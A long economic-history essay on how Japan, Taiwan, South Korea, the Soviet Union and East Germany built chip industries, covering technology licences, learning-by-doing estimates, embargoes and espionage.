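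Besides bank loans, Japanese chipmakers had income from their other businesses. Sigurdson stresses that they were diversified electrical companies, which invested this income in chips until the early 1990s. In 1989 a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that American chip companies were "too fragmented" to compete with such rivals and called for consolidation. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) rejected the idea that American companies could recover only by copying the keiretsu, Japan's groups of affiliated companies. By then American companies had regained the lead, largely with logic chips, without reorganising into such groups. Ample funding was a great advantage in mass-produced memory, but less so where design mattered more.

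Group ownership explains even less about steppers. Mitsubishi's president had financed Nikon's founding in 1917, but Pieczulewski found no shareholdings tying Nikon or Canon to their chipmaking customers in the early 1990s.

### Did the project cause the success?

Sakakibara thought so, and credited the joint laboratory above all. Sigurdson reports a broad consensus that the project was an exceptional success, but also dissent among company insiders, who argue that it benefited only the equipment makers because the researchers on loan had little backing from their companies' business departments and the work neglected microprocessors and software.

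The size of the budget is weak evidence for the project. Sakakibara puts it at two or three times what the five companies would otherwise have spent on chip research each year. Sigurdson puts the project's early funding at 3 to 4 percent of Japanese companies' chip sales. Together, these figures imply that the companies would otherwise have spent only 1 to 2 percent of sales on chip research, which is implausibly low for chipmakers. Sakakibara's multiple is probably too high, or it covers only research on the next generation of chips. The whole project cost about $72 million a year, while in 1977 Texas Instruments spent $96 million on research and Motorola spent $110 million.

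Japan had an optics industry before the project began. Nikon had ground microscope lenses since 1925 and in the 1960s built ruling engines, which cut very fine, evenly spaced lines. Addison's *Oral History Interview Shoichiro Yoshida* reports that Yoshida, who led Nikon's stepper work, had designed telescopes and ruling engines. Yet Yoshida called Nikon's later position in the world market a gift from the association's order. Canon, a rough comparison, had similar optical skills but an order for a different machine, and its stepper appeared three years after Nikon's. The order may have saved Nikon up to three years, though part of the difference reflects Canon's shortage of engineers.

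Protection at home explains Japan's success in chips better than its success in chipmaking machines. Japan limited chip imports by quota until the mid-1970s, and American executives called the project a trade barrier because its patents were closed to them. MITI opened the patents to American licensees in January 1980. In equipment, however, foreign companies still had half the Japanese market that year, and GCA had 30 percent of stepper sales in 1984. Nikon's main advantage at home was having customers willing to spend years helping it improve a bad machine.

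The chipmakers could wait for Japanese equipment because they had American machines to use in the meantime. The project spent between a quarter and a third of its money, roughly $70 million to $95 million, in the United States on the best production and test equipment available. Japan belonged to CoCom and was not a target of its export controls. Without GCA's machines, Nikon would have had no model to take apart, and the chipmakers would have had to build their 64K lines around an unproven stepper or wait for a better one.

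After Japan's chip industry slumped in the 1990s, the government launched a series of new consortia modelled on the VLSI project, as Fujimura recounts in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*. They did not restore Japan's lead, and ASML took much of Nikon's and Canon's market. In 1976 the five companies in the VLSI project had a single target, IBM's rumoured computer, and a deadline of 1980. By the 1990s chips had become far more varied, and Japanese companies no longer had one leader to copy.

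## Taiwan and South Korea, 1976–1992: trained engineers and borrowed money

Japan's chipmakers were already large electrical companies with working production lines when they began their joint research in 1976. Most Taiwanese electronics companies were then small and assembled products for foreign customers. South Korea had one small plant that processed its own wafers and many that packaged foreign chips. By 1992 Samsung was developing new memory chips as early as any American or Japanese company, and Taiwan's TSMC was the leading foundry. Both countries could buy machines and licences abroad, but they were short of people who had run a chip line, and South Korea was also short of companies that could survive years of losses.

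### Taiwan's licence from RCA

In 1973 the Taiwanese government merged three laboratories into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). It began with a staff of 400, ten of whom had doctorates, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*. In 1974, seven men met in Taipei and agreed on a plan for a chip industry. One of them, Pan Wen-yuan, was a Chinese-American engineer who had run a laboratory at the electronics company RCA. He proposed that ITRI license RCA's technology, and Sun Yun-suan, the minister of economic affairs, agreed to spend $10 million on the deal, about 1/29 of the cost of Japan's four-year VLSI project.

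Robert Tsao, one of the first trainees, says in the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2012) that ITRI compared 14 possible suppliers. ITRI chose RCA because the company led in CMOS, a type of circuit whose low power use suits small consumer goods. The process was old, with features of 7 microns when the most advanced computer chips needed 3 microns. ITRI planned to make chips for electronic watches, a growing market that did not need anything finer.

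The two sides signed on 5 March 1976, and the first 19 engineers left for the United States in April. Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) counts more than 30 trainees in all, most of whom had already worked in Taiwanese electronics companies. Futu's *The Hero Behind Taiwan's Semiconductor Industry*, which relies on the book *The New Argonauts*, gives 37 engineers and a year of training. They worked at four RCA sites:

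| Site | What the engineers learned |
|---|---|
| New Jersey | Chip design |
| Ohio | Improving the manufacturing process |
| California | Checking quality |
| Florida | Managing equipment |

The training also covered factory management. Tsao told the Computer History Museum that he learned all of RCA's planning and management rules in two months and took them home, where other Taiwanese chip companies later adopted them. He had meant to stay longer, but ITRI called him back to deal with problems at the plant it was building. One problem was that the contract required ITRI to buy and run the same equipment as RCA. This was awkward for ITRI but made technical sense, because engineers have to readjust a recipe when they move it to a different model of machine.

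The plant, in Hsinchu County, processed 3-inch wafers. It opened on 29 October 1977. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that the hosts forgot to give visitors protective clothing for the cleanroom, and staff spent the next two months removing the dust. According to the IT History Society's *Chintay Shih*, the pilot run began at the end of 1977, about 20 months after the first trainees left Taiwan.

Asterisk reports that within six months 70 percent of the plant's chips worked, against 50 percent in RCA's own factories. Chintay Shih, the first plant manager, was better placed to know and more cautious, telling Taiwan Today that the plant overtook RCA's yield "in a few years". The yields show that the transfer worked, but they do not prove that the engineers RCA trained had become better than RCA's own, because watch chips are small and small chips have higher yields. In 1978 Taiwan made more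 than a million chips with RCA's technology.

### From the pilot plant to UMC and TSMC

ITRI, a research institute, had neither the capital nor the sales staff to run a chip business, so in 1980 it set up United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC). It gave UMC the pilot plant, the process instructions and some of the engineers who knew how to use them. Tsao later led UMC. Moving the RCA process from ITRI into the new company took about three more years, roughly as long as it had taken to bring the process from America. By 1985 UMC was Taiwan's most profitable company.

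ITRI then started a programme to develop more advanced chips for computers, but Morris Chang, who became ITRI's president in 1985, doubted that Taiwan could compete with finished chips of its own. He had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments and been president of General Instrument, both American chip companies. Chang turned the programme into Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which would make only chips that other companies had designed. Such a foundry did not need the design skills or brand that Taiwan lacked, and it could learn from every customer's orders.

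Philips, the Dutch electronics company, was the only foreign chipmaker willing to invest in TSMC. SemiWiki reports that it paid $58 million for 27.5 percent, while the government took 48 percent and asked several of Taiwan's richest families, who owned plastics, textile and chemical businesses, for the rest. If everyone paid the same price per share, the government would have paid about $101 million and the families $52 million, for a total of about $211 million. Zippia's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company company history timeline* gives the government only 21 percent, but SemiWiki's fuller breakdown is more convincing.

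Philips also transferred its manufacturing technology and patents to TSMC. The patents mattered because large chipmakers protected themselves from lawsuits by licensing one another's inventions, and a new company had nothing to offer in exchange. Philips and TSMC's later *Technology Co-operation Agreement*, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mentions such cross-licences with third parties as part of the support for making Philips's chips. TSMC says the two companies did joint process research from the start.

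Many of the people who ran these companies had trained at RCA. F.C. Tseng became vice chairman of TSMC, and Tsai Ming-kai became chairman of the chip designer MediaTek. ITRI deliberately kept supplying the industry with staff. Under Taiwan's conscription law, graduates could work there for four years instead of doing military service, so ITRI could recruit about 400 of the best engineering graduates each year. It aimed for 15 percent of its employees to leave annually, and about 85 percent of those who left joined Taiwanese firms. By the late 1990s, some 40 percent of managers in Hsinchu Science Park, the industrial estate next to ITRI, had worked at the institute. ITRI also paid for 120 employees to take doctorates. Asterisk gives an average cost of $400,000 each, which makes the total about $48 million, nearly five times the price of the RCA deal.

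According to Zippia, TSMC started two process generations behind its competitors, reached 1 micron in 1991 and was the world's top-rated foundry by 1992. Zippia is a careers website, so these dates are less certain than those for RCA. On that timeline, Taiwan took 11 years from the first trainee to TSMC's founding and about 16 to TSMC's top rating. American chipmakers were producing 1-micron chips by 1986, according to the General Accounting Office, which would put TSMC at least five years behind in 1991. A foundry could do well with such a lag because many customers did not need the finest process.

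### Samsung and the 64K memory chip

Ki-Dong Kang, a Korean-American engineer who had worked at Motorola, founded South Korea's first wafer-processing plant in 1974, ran out of money and sold it to Samsung. Samsung's engineers therefore had about eight years of practice with transistors and simple circuits before the company tried anything harder. Kim Choong-Ki started the country's first chip laboratory at a new state graduate school in 1975, and it also trained engineers in those years (StatNano, 2022). But in 1983 wafer processing was still only 4.3 percent of South Korean chip production, and the rest was assembly.

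Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, decided in February 1983 to invest heavily in memory chips. According to S. Ran Kim's *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics* (1997), the company chose DRAM because the DRAM market was larger than the markets for other memory chips and the Japanese had recently shown that a latecomer could succeed in it. DRAM circuits were also relatively simple, so a company with weak designers could compete if it mastered manufacturing.

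A Samsung team spent six months collecting information on the technology and a month in the United States looking for a licensor. Many companies refused, but Micron Technology, an American memory maker, agreed to license its 64K design. Japan's Sharp supplied process technology. Samsung set up a subsidiary in Silicon Valley, where it could recruit experienced engineers who did not want to move to Korea. It ran one team there and another in Korea, both led by Korean-American scientists from established American companies. The Korean engineers trained in the United States, and the two teams shared their research.

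*A study on the process model of knowledge absorptive capacity* (Ali and Park, 2012) describes the order in which Samsung learned. Samsung at first only assembled 64K chips, using technology bought as a package, then worked out how to process the wafers. It had a working 64K chip in November 1983, nine months after Lee's decision. Volume production began in mid-1984, and exports to the United States began that autumn. For the next chip, the 256K, Samsung licensed only the circuit design from Micron and developed the process itself. The Korean team had a chip in October 1984, and the American team finished early in 1985, when volume production began.

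Linsu Kim, a South Korean scholar of innovation, dated the development of each generation of DRAM in the leading countries and in South Korea, where Samsung was the front-runner throughout. Ali and Park reproduce his figures:

| Generation | First in the US or Japan | First in South Korea | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 1979 | 1983 | 4 years |
| 256K | 1982 | 1984 | 2 years |
| 1M | 1985 | 1986 | 1 year |
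| 4M | Late 1987 | Early 1988 | 6 months |
| 16M | Early 1990 | Mid-1990 | 3 months |
| 64M | Late 1992 | Late 1992 | None |

Other accounts broadly agree with the end of the series. Yoshioka, in *韓国半導体産業の技術発展* (Technological Development of the Korean Semiconductor Industry), judges that Samsung caught up with the Japanese at 16M and led from 64M. Asia Business Daily's *From Kim Kwang-ho to Kim Ki-nam* calls Samsung's 64M chip of 1992 the world's first. The smaller gaps in the table are less reliable than the large ones. S. Ran Kim dates Samsung's 1M chip to 1985, a year earlier than Linsu Kim does, which would eliminate the lag at 1M.

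These dates also refer to development, and Samsung's sales took longer to catch up. In 1986 its newest chip was about a year behind, but by S. Ran Kim's figures it had only 1.4 percent of the world memory market. That share had been close to zero in 1984, and it rose to 5.6 percent in 1988 and 10.2 percent in 1993, by which time Samsung led the DRAM market.

Hyundai's experience suggests how much the earlier practice helped. The group entered the business in the same year as Samsung and also opened a Silicon Valley subsidiary, but it had never made electronics. It chose a different memory chip to avoid competing with the Japanese, then found that the design did not suit mass production. In 1985 it switched to DRAM with designs from Vitelic, a small American company, and fewer than 30 percent of its 256K chips worked. Hyundai did not become profitable until 1988, and it did so largely because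 it had learned the process by making 256K chips for Texas Instruments since 1986. Both groups had money and could buy any machine they wanted, so Hyundai was slowed by a shortage of people who knew how to make chips.

### Who paid for the losses

Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG), the three South Korean groups that entered the chip business, all lost heavily on it until 1987. They could bear the losses because they were chaebol, family-controlled groups of companies in many industries. The member companies owned shares in one another, and the chairman's office could move capital between them. Profitable members therefore paid for the chip business, and their outside shareholders bore part of the cost without having chosen the investment. The chairman could also move people, and Samsung staffed its chip business with the best employees of its other companies.

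The state's contribution came mostly earlier and indirectly. From 1973 to 1979 the government, which controlled the banks, directed cheap loans to companies that would build steel, shipbuilding, machinery and chemical plants. S. Ran Kim reports that these "policy loans" made up about 60 percent of lending by the big banks in the late 1970s, at interest rates below inflation. At an illustrative interest rate of 10 percent and inflation of 15 percent, a company that borrowed 100 won would repay 110 won a year later, which would buy only what about 96 won bought at the start. The bank, and ultimately its depositors, would bear the loss.

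In return, the companies had to export almost from the start, which stopped them from living off a protected home market. Chipmakers received little of this money, and the electronics industry's association complained that the few measures meant for the industry were almost useless. But by the start of the 1980s, the loans had helped the ten largest chaebol grow to about a fifth of South Korean industrial production, and groups of that size could absorb several years of losses on a new business.

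The policy left small and medium-sized companies with little access to credit. S. Ran Kim traces the weakness of South Korea's makers of chip equipment and materials to this lack of credit. The country had to keep importing what these firms did not make.

Foreign buyers also helped end the losses. In 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement under which the Japanese government encouraged its chipmakers to cut production. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) estimates that for 64K and 256K chips the agreement had about the same effect as a 25 percent rise in Japanese producers' costs. South Korean companies had just built plants for these chips and could sell them while their strongest rivals were limiting output. S. Ran Kim regards this as the main reason for the breakthrough of 1987. Samsung and Hyundai also had to survive until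 then, and a company with no rich parent might have closed in 1986.

### Learning by doing

Chipmakers usually lose money on a new product at first because most early chips fail. As many as 90 percent may be defective at the start and fewer than 10 percent later on. Economists call the resulting fall in cost learning by doing, and they measure it against cumulative output, the total that a company has made since it began. Irwin and Klenow's estimates for DRAM are the best known. They used quarterly sales by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, for seven generations from 4K to 16M, and assumed that

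cost = v × E^β

where v is a constant for each company, E is its production experience and β is a negative number. Each doubling of E cuts the cost by the same proportion, 1 − 2^β. On average they found a cut of 20 percent, which corresponds to a β of about −0.32. A chip that costs $10 to make when experience stands at one million units would cost $8 at two million and $6.40 at four million.

To see whether companies also learn from their rivals, Irwin and Klenow counted rivals' chips towards E, multiplied by a weight they estimated from the data. A weight of 1 would mean that a company learns as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own, and a weight of 0 that it learns nothing from it. The table gives their results for the generations Samsung sold.

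| Generation | Fall in cost per doubling | Weight of a domestic rival's chip | Weight of a foreign rival's chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 22.9% | 0.335 | 0.425 |
| 256K | 19.6% | 0.328 | 0.369 |
| 1M | 18.4% | 0.130 | 0.247 |
| 4M | 18.7% | 0.450 | 0.465 |
| 16M | 16.0% | 0.233 | 0.274 |

Across all generations, the weights average 0.28 for domestic rivals and 0.32 for foreign ones, a difference too small to matter. A company therefore learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a chip made by another company, whether domestic or foreign. The rest of the world produced so much more than any one company that its combined output still added more to E than the company's own did.

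Suppose the world has made 100 million chips of one generation. The leading company has made 20 million of them and a newcomer has made one million. With a weight of 0.3 for rivals' chips, and the same v for both:

- The leader's experience is 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44 million.
- The newcomer's experience is 1 + 0.3 × 99 = 30.7 million.
- The newcomer's cost is (44 / 30.7)^0.32, or about 1.12 times the leader's.

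If the leader's chip costs $5 to make and sells for $5, the newcomer's costs about $5.61, and its owners must cover a loss of 61 cents on each chip. If no experience spread between companies, the leader would have the experience of making 20 million chips and the newcomer only one million. The newcomer's cost would then be 2.6 times the leader's, or about $13.10, and its owners would lose more than $8 a chip. A chaebol could afford to lose 61 cents a chip for several years, but probably not $8.

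Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, assuming that a company with a larger share charges a larger markup. With a demand elasticity of −1.8, a company with 18 percent of the market would have a cost equal to 90 percent of the price. That cost is net of the future savings the company expects from making an extra chip today. When they allowed costs to drift over time for other reasons, the average learning rate hardly changed, at 18 percent, but the estimate for 1M chips fell to 1.3 percent and the one for 4M chips rose to 31.5 percent. The average is therefore much more reliable than the estimate for any one generation.

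Other estimates tend to be lower. Chung (2001) used a South Korean chipmaker's yields instead of prices and found that costs fell by 17 percent per doubling for 64K chips and 9 percent for 256K. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* reports smaller effects after accounting for companies making several products at once, and it reports that learning is faster early in a product's life. A lower rate would narrow the gap between newcomer and leader in the example, with or without spillovers.

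Companies also had to work deliberately to learn from production, so two with the same output could learn at different speeds. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the gains from experience to deliberate work on yields, and adds that some of the knowledge is lost when a company moves a process to another plant. When Samsung had a low yield, it formed a team of planners, researchers, engineers and production workers, often under the direct control of senior managers, to check every possible cause.

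Irwin and Klenow found clear evidence that experience with one chip generation lowered costs in the next in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. This favoured latecomers, because each new generation gave them a fairly fresh start. Seven companies that had not made 16K chips entered the market at 64K, while five left. The finding is compatible with the shrinking lag in Linsu Kim's table, because Irwin and Klenow measured how production volume affects cost, while the lag shrank as Samsung's engineers got faster at developing new chips. That skill does not depend directly on how many chips the company has sold.

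### What an embargoed state would lack

Licences saved Taiwan and South Korea from inventing processes that others already had. Taiwan's agreement with RCA required the company to share later improvements in design and manufacturing, and Micron's licence gave Samsung a working design to start from. Licensors could still refuse, and Samsung was rejected several times. Hitachi did not license its DRAM technology to Goldstar until 1989. But both countries could turn to other sellers, an option an embargoed state would not have.

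Equipment did not hold either country back. South Korea still imported 91 percent of its chip production equipment in 1994, and 52 percent of those imports came from Japan, whose toolmakers had grown strong in the previous decade. A researcher at Hyundai told S. Ran Kim that relying on imports was even an advantage, because Hyundai could choose the best machine from any American or Japanese supplier, while Japanese chipmakers tended to buy from their usual partners. The imported machines probably shortened the work, but Hyundai's early yields show that they could not replace skills. Yoshioka describes an earlier view among scholars that South Korean companies entered the industry without first building up skills, by raising money and importing the latest machines.

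Foreign customers gave the new plants orders to learn from. RCA agreed to buy back some of the wafers ITRI made, and according to TSMC, Philips became a major customer of the company as well as a shareholder. South Korea exported 90 percent of its chip production in 1994, and its own electronics companies used little of the memory it made. Because costs fall as cumulative output grows, a country limited to its home market learns more slowly, even if its engineers are equally good. It also misses the complaints of demanding buyers, which help plants find and fix defects.

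Returning emigrants brought knowledge that licences did not cover. Pan planned Taiwan's programme with the RCA deal already in mind, and Chang staffed TSMC with American-trained managers, according to the National Academies' *21st Century Manufacturing* (2013). The National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* notes that some of the first RCA trainees were already living in the United States. To attract more people from abroad, Taiwan's government provided good housing, medical services and a bilingual school at Hsinchu Science Park. Samsung offered Korean-American scientists high salaries and did not require them to move to Korea.

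An embargo can make it harder to hire foreign engineers, but it stops people less reliably than it stops machines. Chinese chipmakers later recruited experienced engineers from Taiwan and South Korea.

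## The Soviet Union, East Germany and Russia: chips under embargo

In the 1970s the Soviet Union had more engineers than Taiwan or South Korea, and its planners could keep a loss-making chip plant open for as long as they liked. But CoCom's controls denied it the machines and licences that saved the other two so much time, and few customers outside the Soviet bloc bought its electronics. Soviet engineers therefore copied Western products, while trade officials and spies acquired the machines to make them. East Germany did the same with far less money, and Russia lost its foreign suppliers again in 2022.

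### Copying IBM

Soviet institutes designed their own computers until the late 1960s, and some, such as Sergei Lebedev's BESM-6, were good. But the institutes worked separately, so a program written for one machine seldom ran on another. IBM had solved this in 1964 with System/360, a family of small and large computers that ran the same programs. Soviet officials wanted a similar family and argued over how to get one. Lebedev opposed copying IBM, and some of his colleagues preferred to work with ICL, a British manufacturer that was willing to cooperate. At the end of 1969 officials chose IBM's design, largely because so much software already existed for it.

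Six allied countries joined the project, whose computers were called the Unified System, or Ryad. It involved more than 20,000 scientists and engineers and some 70 firms, according to *Globalisation, microelectronics, and the demise of the GDR*, a review essay on three histories of East German technology. CIA analysts judged in *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) that copying a proven commercial design carried little risk and saved the Soviets most of the cost of software development.

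Copying IBM also caused a delay, because engineers could not start until IBM had announced the original and somebody had obtained a machine or its documents. They then had to work out the design and find Soviet parts for it. The first Ryad generation, based on System/360, and the second, based on System/370, each reached users seven to eight years after IBM's originals. When the first Ryad machines arrived in about 1972, IBM was already shipping System/370.

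### Copying chips

Soviet chip designers also worked from American models. The KR580IK80A was a modified version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor, and its makers kept Intel's part number. The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) traced most Soviet integrated circuits to a Western original. CIA analysts, who had identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor, found that the designers adapted the American circuits to Soviet manufacturing processes. The analysts also knew of at least one capable Soviet design, which an American company had examined in 1978.

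To copy a chip, engineers photograph its layers, trace the connections and redraw the circuit. The CIA estimated that copying a microprocessor would take a team one to four years. The drawing does not show how the maker deposited each film or at what temperature, so the engineers still have to develop a process that yields working chips. The Defense Department expected copying to become much slower as chips grew to hundreds of thousands of connections.

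Soviet factories had particular trouble making large chips. Many Soviet microprocessors were "bit-slice" designs, which spread one processor over several small chips that each handled two or four bits of a number. Small chips have higher yields, so a factory with a poor process can still make them. Soviet engineers used this approach even with types of transistor for which Western companies considered it inefficient, which the CIA took as a sign of weak manufacturing.

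### How far behind?

The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* contains the American intelligence agencies' joint 1983 estimate, which covered military technology in general. The two 1985 reports covered computers and chips in more detail.

| Date | What the analysts compared | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Microelectronics as a whole | 10–12 years | US Department of Defense |
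| 1983 | Technology for future weapons | About 5 years; up to 15 in parts of computing | CIA |
| 1984 | Memory chips | 3–5 years | CIA |
| 1984 | Microprocessors | 4–6 years | CIA |
| 1984 | Mainframe computers | 7–8 years | CIA |
| 1984 | Fast magnetic disks | About 10 years | CIA |
| 1985 | Microelectronics as a whole | 4–6 years | US Department of Defense |

CIA analysts produced the 1984 figures by matching each Soviet civilian product with the American one that did the same job and comparing their first delivery dates. They drew on Soviet catalogues, journals, trade fairs and emigrants' accounts. For example, the Soviet K1804 came six years after the AMD chip it copied, and the K1800 came seven years after its Motorola original.

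The CIA acknowledged that accounting for quantity and quality would add several years to most of its estimates of the Soviet lag. For mainframes it added about four years, bringing the lag to 11 to 12 years. Western and Japanese companies shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000. Such small production runs also made it slower for factories to find the causes of defects.

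The two reports of 1985 give the same range for microprocessors and for microelectronics as a whole, but they may not be independent. The Defense Department released the second one, and the covering note in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* shows that Gates, then the CIA's head of analysis, was also sending out copies. The Defense Department, which wanted tighter export controls, stressed how much the gap had shrunk, while the CIA expected the American lead to grow by one to three years by 1986. Muscovites were gloomier. *The Crisis in Soviet Computer Science* recounts a joke, which Janouch heard in several versions, in which Japanese experts tell their Soviet hosts that they had thought the Soviets were 15 or 20 years behind but now believe the lag is "forever".

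### CoCom in practice

CoCom had no inspectors or courts of its own, so each member enforced its embargo lists under national law. Austria, Sweden and Switzerland did not belong but generally complied. The system was weakest where a dealer could buy a machine legally in one country, send it to a second under a false description and forward it to a third.

The Soviet Union had two programmes for getting around the controls. One, run by the Military Industrial Commission, which supervised weapons development, collected single items to copy. Ministries sent the commission lists of documents and equipment they wanted, and it passed them to the KGB, military intelligence and the trade organisations, with a budget of about half a billion roubles a year. One request was for documents on three models of the IBM 370. Another was for an American memory-chip tester, and copying its design saved the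 Soviets several hundred man-years of work. These details come from Soviet records, most of which probably reached the West through Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who spied for France.

About a third of the requests fully or partly succeeded each year. The Defense Department concluded that controls and counter-espionage were having some effect. The number of requests was also growing by about 15 percent a year, so the ministries evidently found the programme useful.

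The second programme bought large numbers of machines for production lines. The Soviets acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip equipment in about ten years, for every stage from growing silicon crystals to final testing. In one year in the early 1970s they illegally obtained 30 crystal pullers, 99 diffusion furnaces, ten mask aligners and three testers. They also bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, legally at first, because CoCom did not restrict it until about 1980.

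Most of the equipment came through private dealers. Richard Mueller, a West German, had more than 75 companies in several countries and supplied the Soviets with computers and chip equipment worth tens of millions of dollars between 1978 and 1983. Late in 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized much of a shipment that included seven VAX computers from the American company DEC, which the Soviets wanted for chip design. Dealers like Mueller charged a fee or commission and carried the legal risk. Large companies broke the rules too. In 1987 the US government discovered that a subsidiary of Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers.

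These imports cost hard currency, the dollars and West German marks that Western sellers accepted. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a state committee rationed this currency for legal purchases and turned to the intelligence services when it could not buy openly. The Soviet Union could earn dollars by selling oil and gas, but East Germany had much less to sell.

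### East Germany's megabit chip

East Germany earned much of its income from the West by selling machine tools. By the late 1970s customers wanted electronic controls in them, and East German factories had to import many of the chips, which reduced their profits. The government made microelectronics a priority but did not invest large sums until the 1980s. In eight years the country's chip production rose almost ninefold. Even so, East Germany's share of the world microelectronics market halved during the decade, to 0.4 percent, and the country remained four to five years behind West Germany and seven to eight behind the United States.

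In 1986 the government ordered the microelectronics research centre in Dresden to develop a memory chip holding a million bits, together with Carl Zeiss Jena. Zeiss Jena was the eastern half of the optics company whose western half now makes ASML's lenses. Their equipment and know-how came from three places:

| Source | What it supplied | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| East German makers, chiefly Zeiss Jena and Elektromat Dresden | Production machines | Short runs for a small market |
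| Soviet Union | Cooperation on one version of the megabit chip | Military secrecy; little technology in return for East German exports |
| West Germany, Japan and other embargoing countries | Smuggled machines, including two entire chip factories | Mark-ups, bribes, no service contracts |

The smuggled machines cost more than the legal price because sellers charged for the risk and middlemen needed bribes. Engineers in Dresden also had no toolmaker to call when a machine failed, and they had to keep purchases secret even from engineers elsewhere in the country who could have helped. Some suppliers dropped projects halfway under pressure from their governments. The resulting chips were hard to sell in the West, where buyers might have recognised the infringed patents.

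A shortage of hard currency limited how much Western equipment East Germany could buy. It made profits of up to 50 percent on computers sold to its allies, but they paid in currencies that no Western toolmaker would take. The government earned dollars partly by refining cheap Soviet oil and reselling it in the West, against the bloc's trade rules. It also paid to develop the megabit chip twice, in incompatible versions, one with the Soviet Union and the other with a Japanese partner.

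On 12 September 1988 Zeiss Jena presented a megabit chip to Erich Honecker, the head of state, in front of the press. According to Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, employees had swapped the original for a similar chip shortly before the ceremony, and one of them kept the original. According to Linsu Kim, a scholar who traced Samsung's progress, companies in the United States or Japan had developed a megabit chip in 1985, so East Germany's sample came about three years later. But the DDR Museum's *GDR 1 Megabit Memory Chip* notes that Toshiba had been in mass production for two years and was working on the next generation. East Germany only ever made small quantities of its own chip, which would have cost about a hundred times as much as Toshiba's.

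The cost figures for the two earlier generations are more detailed. They are in East German marks for domestic chips and West German marks for imports, so a direct comparison exaggerates the difference. By the late 1980s, East German planners estimated that it took about 4.4 of their marks to earn one West German mark. The last column adjusts for this rate.

| Chip | East German cost | Western cost | Ratio as quoted | Ratio at 4.4 to 1 |
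|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 40 marks | 4.50 marks | 9 | 2 |
| 256K | 534 marks | 5–7 marks | 76–107 | 17–24 |

East Germany could bear the high cost of making the 64K chip, but the 256K chip was hopelessly expensive, partly because the country made only about half a million of them, when a normal run on the world market was at least 120 million. Irwin and Klenow estimate that each doubling of experience cuts costs by a fifth, so a company with 1/240 of the experience would have costs about six times as high. Poor yields and the price of the plant, spread over so few chips, could account for the rest of the gap.

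The total cost ran to billions of marks, in two currencies that cannot simply be added together. Raymond Stokes, one of the historians in the review, thinks East Germany should have made simpler components and left advanced chips to the Americans and Japanese. The government argued that the machine-tool industry and the Warsaw Pact's weapons needed chips that CoCom would not let it buy. CoCom could also harm East Germany by relaxing its controls. Just as the country was about to start series production of a 16-bit chip for its allies, CoCom took such chips off its list, and the allies could buy them in the West.

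Jungle World, a German weekly, says the money spent on the chip and on training engineers gave the Dresden region an advantage after 1990, when Western chip companies invested there instead of hiring the engineers away.

### What the Stasi's spies were worth

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, had a department for scientific and technical espionage with about 260 full-time staff in 1988. Its informants in the West were often mid-ranking engineers, including one at Texas Instruments. A database of everything they delivered survived the end of the regime by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses 189,725 pieces of this information, from 1970 to 1989, to estimate the effect of the espionage on productivity. Each entry has a date, a code for the source and a list of keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign each entry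 to one or more industries.

They then calculated total factor productivity for each industry in both Germanies. This is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, so it rises when a factory makes more with the same people and machines. In simplified form, they estimated

change in the West–East gap = β × information received earlier + controls

The controls included research spending or patents in both countries and the initial gap. A negative β means the gap narrowed more, or widened less, in industries on which the spies had sent more information. In the 2017 version, an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information reduced the gap by 6.9 percentage points, measured in logarithms.

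The Stasi might have sent spies to industries that were going to do well anyway. To guard against this, Glitz and Meyersson made one set of estimates using only informants who were already in place at the start, and another using the sudden loss of particular informants. The estimated effect was somewhat larger in both. They also found that the information did not predict changes in the gap between West Germany and other developed countries. If it had, the main result would probably have reflected trends in West German industry.

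Most of the benefit of the espionage came from a small number of high-quality items and went to industries already close to the West German level. Electronics was far from that level but still gained a great deal. The economists put its productivity gap at 416 percent in 1989 and estimated that it would have been 562 percent without espionage. Even with the Stasi's help, West German electronics was several times as productive as East German electronics.

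The estimate for the whole economy changed between versions. The 2017 version put the productivity gap between West and East Germany at 189 percent and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary in BSE Focus, gives 9.5 percent larger. The published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), uses a different measure and finds that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower. For example, if East German productivity was 35 percent of the West German level, it would have been about 30 percent without the spies. The basic result changed much less, from 6.9 points per standard deviation to 7.3 in the published study, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022).

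Planners set East German prices, so any productivity comparison depends on how statisticians revalued the country's output. The study also found that espionage displaced some of East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the Stasi's technical espionage a failure because the secrecy it required worked against the open exchange that research needs. Buthmann, who studied the Stasi's role at Carl Zeiss Jena, found that it pursued its own aims there regardless of the harm to the company. These criticisms are compatible with productivity gains from espionage, since stolen documents could help many factories while secrecy slowed the few laboratories trying to reach the frontier.

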